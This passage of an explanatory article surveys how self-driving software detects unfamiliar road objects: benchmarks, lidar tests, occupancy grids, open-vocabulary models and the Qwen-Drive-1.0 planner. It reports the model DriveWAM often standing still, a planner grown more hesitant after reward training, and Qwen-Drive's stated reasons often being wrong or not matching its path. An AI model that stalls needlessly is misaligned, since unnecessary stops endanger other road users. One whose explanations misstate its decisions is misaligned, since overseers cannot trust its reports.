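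No method is best on every benchmark. In Mu and colleagues' comparison, PixOOD has the highest AP on Fishyscapes' version of Lost and Found, at 93.6 against LARAD's 77.8. But on the anomaly track, PixOOD has to flag more than half of the ordinary pixels to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Mu's team attribute LARAD's lower Fishyscapes score to its reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated objects.

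Counting pixels also hides missed objects, because a large animal can cover more pixels than dozens of small boxes. Chan, Lis and colleagues therefore also counted whole regions, treating one as found if its overlap with the flagged area exceeded a set level. At a level of 50%, maximised entropy missed 177 of the 388 obstacles, despite its AP of 85.1. It also marked 158 false regions in 327 photographs, about one for every two. A car that braked for every false region would be unusable, though tracking objects over several frames would remove some of these regions.

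The 2021 paper warns that a good score does not prove that a method is fit for real driving. *ClimaOoD* (2025) describes the existing benchmarks as too small or too limited to reflect real driving conditions. A hundred photographs of conspicuous objects cannot show how often software would raise false alarms over a million miles.

### Unknown objects in laser scans

Results from a newer and larger test are much worse. For *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded 52 driving scenes with lidar and six cameras in clear weather, cloud, rain, snow and darkness. The networks trained only on 19 known classes. Some of the unknown objects were already in the scenes, and the team placed others, including office chairs, ladders and shopping trolleys, on or beside the road.

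The best overall method, LIDO, had to flag 32.7% of the known laser points to catch 95% of the unknown ones. Another method had the highest average precision (AP), at 12.6, but could catch 95% of the unknown points only by flagging every known point as well. It probably gave high scores to a few obvious unknown objects and some of the lowest scores in the scene to others. A car's software has to use one threshold, and AP does not measure how well a method works at any single threshold.

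Yan and colleagues tested such a threshold by setting it, for each method, to catch 95% of the unknown points in a set of validation scenes, then applying it to new scenes. With LIDO, the overlap between the flagged points and the real unknown objects was 1.07%. Unless LIDO missed nearly all the unknown points, this means only about one in 90 flagged points belonged to an unknown object. The flags also replaced many correct labels, so the average overlap for the 19 known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0%.

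The rarity of unknown points explains much of this, just as the rarity of guns explains most false alarms on school cameras. The scores are not directly comparable with those for photographs, because lidar records an object as a scatter of points and the test scenes came from new places. When the team added cameras to one of the networks, its AP fell under all five scoring methods they tried.

### Filled or empty

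A car can also avoid an object by measuring its shape, without comparing it to any class. Pinggera and colleagues did this with two cameras 21 centimetres apart. For each small patch of the image, their software fits one surface that lies roughly flat, like a road, and another that stands up, like an obstacle. It reports an obstacle when the upright surface explains the two camera images sufficiently better:

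$$\ln p(\text{images}\mid\text{obstacle})-\ln p(\text{images}\mid\text{free space})>\ln\gamma$$

The threshold $\gamma$ sets how much better the fit must be. The method could detect objects as low as 5 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres. A car braking at 7 m/s², the limit Uber used, can stop within that distance only if it is travelling below about 37 mph, even if its brakes reach full force instantly.

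Occupancy prediction extends the idea to all the space around the car. The software divides that space into small cells, called voxels, and predicts whether each one is filled. Some versions also predict how the contents are moving. A planner can then steer around filled cells even if no label fits their contents, which could help with gates or a pickup that sticks out into the next lane.

The nuScenes grid in the driving model *Qwen-Drive-1.0* is typical, with 200 by 200 by 16 cells, each 40 centimetres wide and high. The grid could therefore show a plank 5 centimetres thick and a rock 40 centimetres high as the same occupied cell. It extends 40 metres in each horizontal direction, which is too short for a motorway, where a car travelling at 70 mph needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s².

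This version also uses labels, assigning each cell to one of ten classes, including "generic object", "background" and "empty". When the developers merged the labels of nuScenes and OpenScene, they converted OpenScene's "unknown" cells to "empty". If any of those cells held a solid object that nobody had named, the model was trained to treat it as free space.

Occupancy labels also contain errors. An automated process generated OpenScene's labels from laser scans, and sensor errors left some empty cells above the road marked as filled. A model that reproduced these errors could make a car brake unnecessarily, although in one example from the paper the model correctly left those cells empty. In an early stage of training, adding OpenScene to nuScenes reduced the occupancy score on nuScenes from 20.2 to 14.8. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in how the two datasets define and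 produce labels.

### A plastic bag or a rock

A filled cell does not show whether the object in it is dangerous. To see the effect, suppose that hitting a rock has a penalty of 100, hitting a plastic bag has none, and braking hard in fast traffic has a penalty of 10. The table gives the average penalty per object for a car that encounters only bags and rocks.

| Share of rocks | Always drive on | Always brake | Brake only for rocks |
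|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 5 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

A car that cannot tell rocks from bags must either drive into both or brake for both. Driving into both is the better policy when rocks are rare; otherwise, braking for both is better. Telling them apart reduces the penalty by at least 80% in either case.

To decide whether to avoid an object, a car needs to estimate how much harm a collision would do, which doesn't require labelling the object a "bag" or a "rock". Waymo's "damage score" appears to be such an estimate. An object's height can also help the car judge the harm. Pinggera's team treated objects lower than 5 centimetres as harmless, but a steel plate with a sharp edge may be lower than that and could still do damage.

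Simulations with several driving models suggest that too much caution can be dangerous. In 916 scenarios run by the Qwen team, a model called DriveWAM often stood still or moved forward only briefly. It had the lowest rate of at-fault close encounters, at 5%, but the highest rate of close encounters overall, at 56%. The team point out that a nearly stationary car remains exposed to the traffic behind it. The results show the danger of unnecessary stops, but they do not establish why DriveWAM hesitated or whether occupancy prediction causes such stops.

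### Labels as free text

Open-vocabulary models replace the fixed output layer with a comparison between pictures and words. One network turns an image region into a list of numbers, $\mathbf{v}$, and another turns each phrase into a list of the same length, $\mathbf{t}_k$. Training on captioned pictures brings matching pairs close together. The model then scores each phrase by how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

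$$s_k=\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{t}_k}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{t}_k\rVert}$$

If a model takes its labels as text, an engineer can add "ladder" by typing the word, without retraining. But the model can still only assign labels from the phrases it is given, so someone has to think of ladders before the car encounters one.

These models can also help flag objects without naming them. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes a method that reached an AP of 69.5 on Fishyscapes' Lost and Found images, compared with 46.0 for an earlier detector with the same backbone. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an AP of 92.8 on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track without retraining.

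Another system, OoDDINO, uses the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO to find as many objects as it can, then suppresses those that do not seem anomalous. Its FPR95 of 0.05% on the obstacle track is the lowest in Mu and colleagues' comparison. They argue that systems like this, which run several large models in sequence, are too slow for a car.

They also argue that a detector must consider where an object is as well as what it is, because a traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but a hazard in the lane. To train their own detector to do this, they made more than 6,000 pictures by moving ordinary background objects from Cityscapes onto the road. The objects look familiar, so the detector has to learn that they are in the wrong place.

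### With and without the list

Multimodal language models can go further and write their own label. Kisel and colleagues tested whether this makes them better classifiers in their 2026 study of ImageNet. In one test, they gave the models all 1,000 category names and asked for the one that best described the main object. In the other, they gave only a few sample answers to show how specific the label should be.

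To score free-text answers against ImageNet's labels, the team replaced each answer with the nearest of the 1,000 category names. They measured nearness with a text encoder, which turns words into numbers so that phrases with similar meanings lie close together. They did the same when a model was given the list but produced an answer that was not on it. Some earlier studies had looked for the category name inside the answer, or had counted every off-list answer as wrong.

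The table gives accuracy on 31,250 photographs, using ImageNet's original labels.

| Model | List, off-list answers wrong | List, off-list answers converted | Free text, converted | Off-list answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

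GPT-4o did better with the list, while Qwen3-VL did better without it. Correcting ImageNet's labels raised all these scores but did not change which format suited each model. The two models that benefited from free text also ignored the list most often. They may have had trouble using a prompt with 1,000 names, in which case their results reflect their ability to follow instructions more than their ability to recognise objects.

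The conversion also removes much of what free text could add. For one photograph, GPT-4o answered "seagull", which is not an ImageNet category. The original label was "breakwater", and the annotators' corrected labels were "albatross" and "mountain". However "seagull" was converted, the model could not receive credit for a more accurate name than the list contained. The experiment therefore measures how well free text reproduces a closed list, not how well it names something new.

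Off-list answers would be a poor way to detect unknown objects. GPT-4o gave one for 16.4% of the photographs that contain nothing from the list, about three times its overall rate. Relying on them would still miss five-sixths of those photographs, and by the published counts only about 13% of the off-list answers came from such photographs.

A language model's accuracy depends heavily on which labels it can choose from. On a smaller set of 625 photographs, GPT-4o matched the original label 99.6% of the time when the other options were three random labels. Its score fell to 90.7% when the other three were labels that another classifier tends to confuse with the right one, and to 74.7% when it chose from all 1,000 labels. A language model that can tell a gun from a banana in a demonstration may do much worse at telling a gun from a black umbrella.

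### How *Qwen-Drive-1.0* plans a path

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* combines a language model with a planner that does not receive its fixed labels for objects, occupancy and maps. The model works in these steps:

1. An image encoder and a four-billion-parameter language model process pictures from three forward-facing cameras, taken at four moments over 1.5 seconds.
2. The language model can write a short reason for the next manoeuvre, such as a stop sign ahead.
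3. The planner takes the language model's internal features, the car's speed and recent path, and a navigation instruction.
4. It starts from a random path and refines it in ten steps into 50 positions covering the next five seconds.

The planner first learned to imitate recorded driving from 2.83 million examples. The developers then had it generate several paths for the same scene and rewarded the better ones. In the simulated scenarios, this halved the rate at which the car left the road, from 24% to 12%. It also made the car more hesitant, reducing its progress along the route from 54% to 48%.

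The finished model scored 7.91 on Waymo's test of rare and difficult situations, in which people rate several possible paths. Human driving scored 8.13 on a different part of the same dataset. Writing a reason first made almost no difference. Before the reward training, the model scored 7.78 with reasons and 7.76 without.

The model's stated reasons are often wrong. In the team's own test, it identified the key object in 65% of cases, and both the object and the right decision in 41%. None of the 12 other models exceeded 6% on the combined measure, but not all of them had been trained on explanations in this format, and another Qwen model judged the results. The developers also acknowledge that the path does not always follow the stated reason. The model can confuse a red light 20 metres ahead, which calls for gentle braking, with a child 5 metres ahead, who requires an immediate response.

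### Does a learned planner still need a rule?

Whether an object is flagged as "unknown", marked as a filled cell or given a new word, the car still needs a rule for how to respond. Uber's rule was to treat objects labelled "other" as stationary. Grouping unknown objects together makes it harder to write a better rule. The RoadAnomaly dataset, for example, puts animals and unfamiliar vehicles in one category, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). A deer may jump sideways, while an unfamiliar vehicle will probably follow the lane. Free text can distinguish them, but a rule-based planner can only use the word "deer" if it has a rule for deer.

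One reply is that a learned planner needs no such instructions, because its training data includes many drivers slowing down for things in the road, and it can respond to an object's size, position and movement without naming it. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the planned path slows the car for an animal crossing the road.

An experiment by the same team gives this reply some support. They trained a planner on top of three versions of the language model and tested each on Waymo's rare situations:

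| Training of the language model | Score |
|---|---|
| No driving-specific training | 7.88 |
| Driving questions and answers | 7.91 |
| Driving questions, plus object boxes, occupancy and maps | 7.96 |

The score was only 0.05 points higher with labels for boxes, occupancy and maps, and the developers do not claim that the labels caused the difference. The planner apparently gets most of what it needs from features learned in general training on pictures and text. But the score is an average over many kinds of situation, so it could hide a serious weakness with one kind of object.

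Rare classes are also a problem for a planner that learns from recorded drivers. If few of those drivers met a ladder, the planner has few examples of how to respond to one. It may treat the ladder like a similar object, which is sensible if that object is a fallen pole but dangerous if it is a road marking.

Engineers still write some rules into the reward. One of the benchmarks used for the reward training calculates its score by multiplying a term for avoiding collisions by a term for staying on the driveable area, then by a weighted combination of progress, comfort and time to a possible collision. Someone has to decide what counts as a collision. The car will learn to brake for plastic bags if touching one counts, and it will learn nothing from hitting a rock if the definition omits small debris.

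A learned rule is also harder to inspect than a written one like Uber's. To find out how a learned planner treats ladders, testers have to put ladders in the car's path, at different angles and distances, and record what it does.
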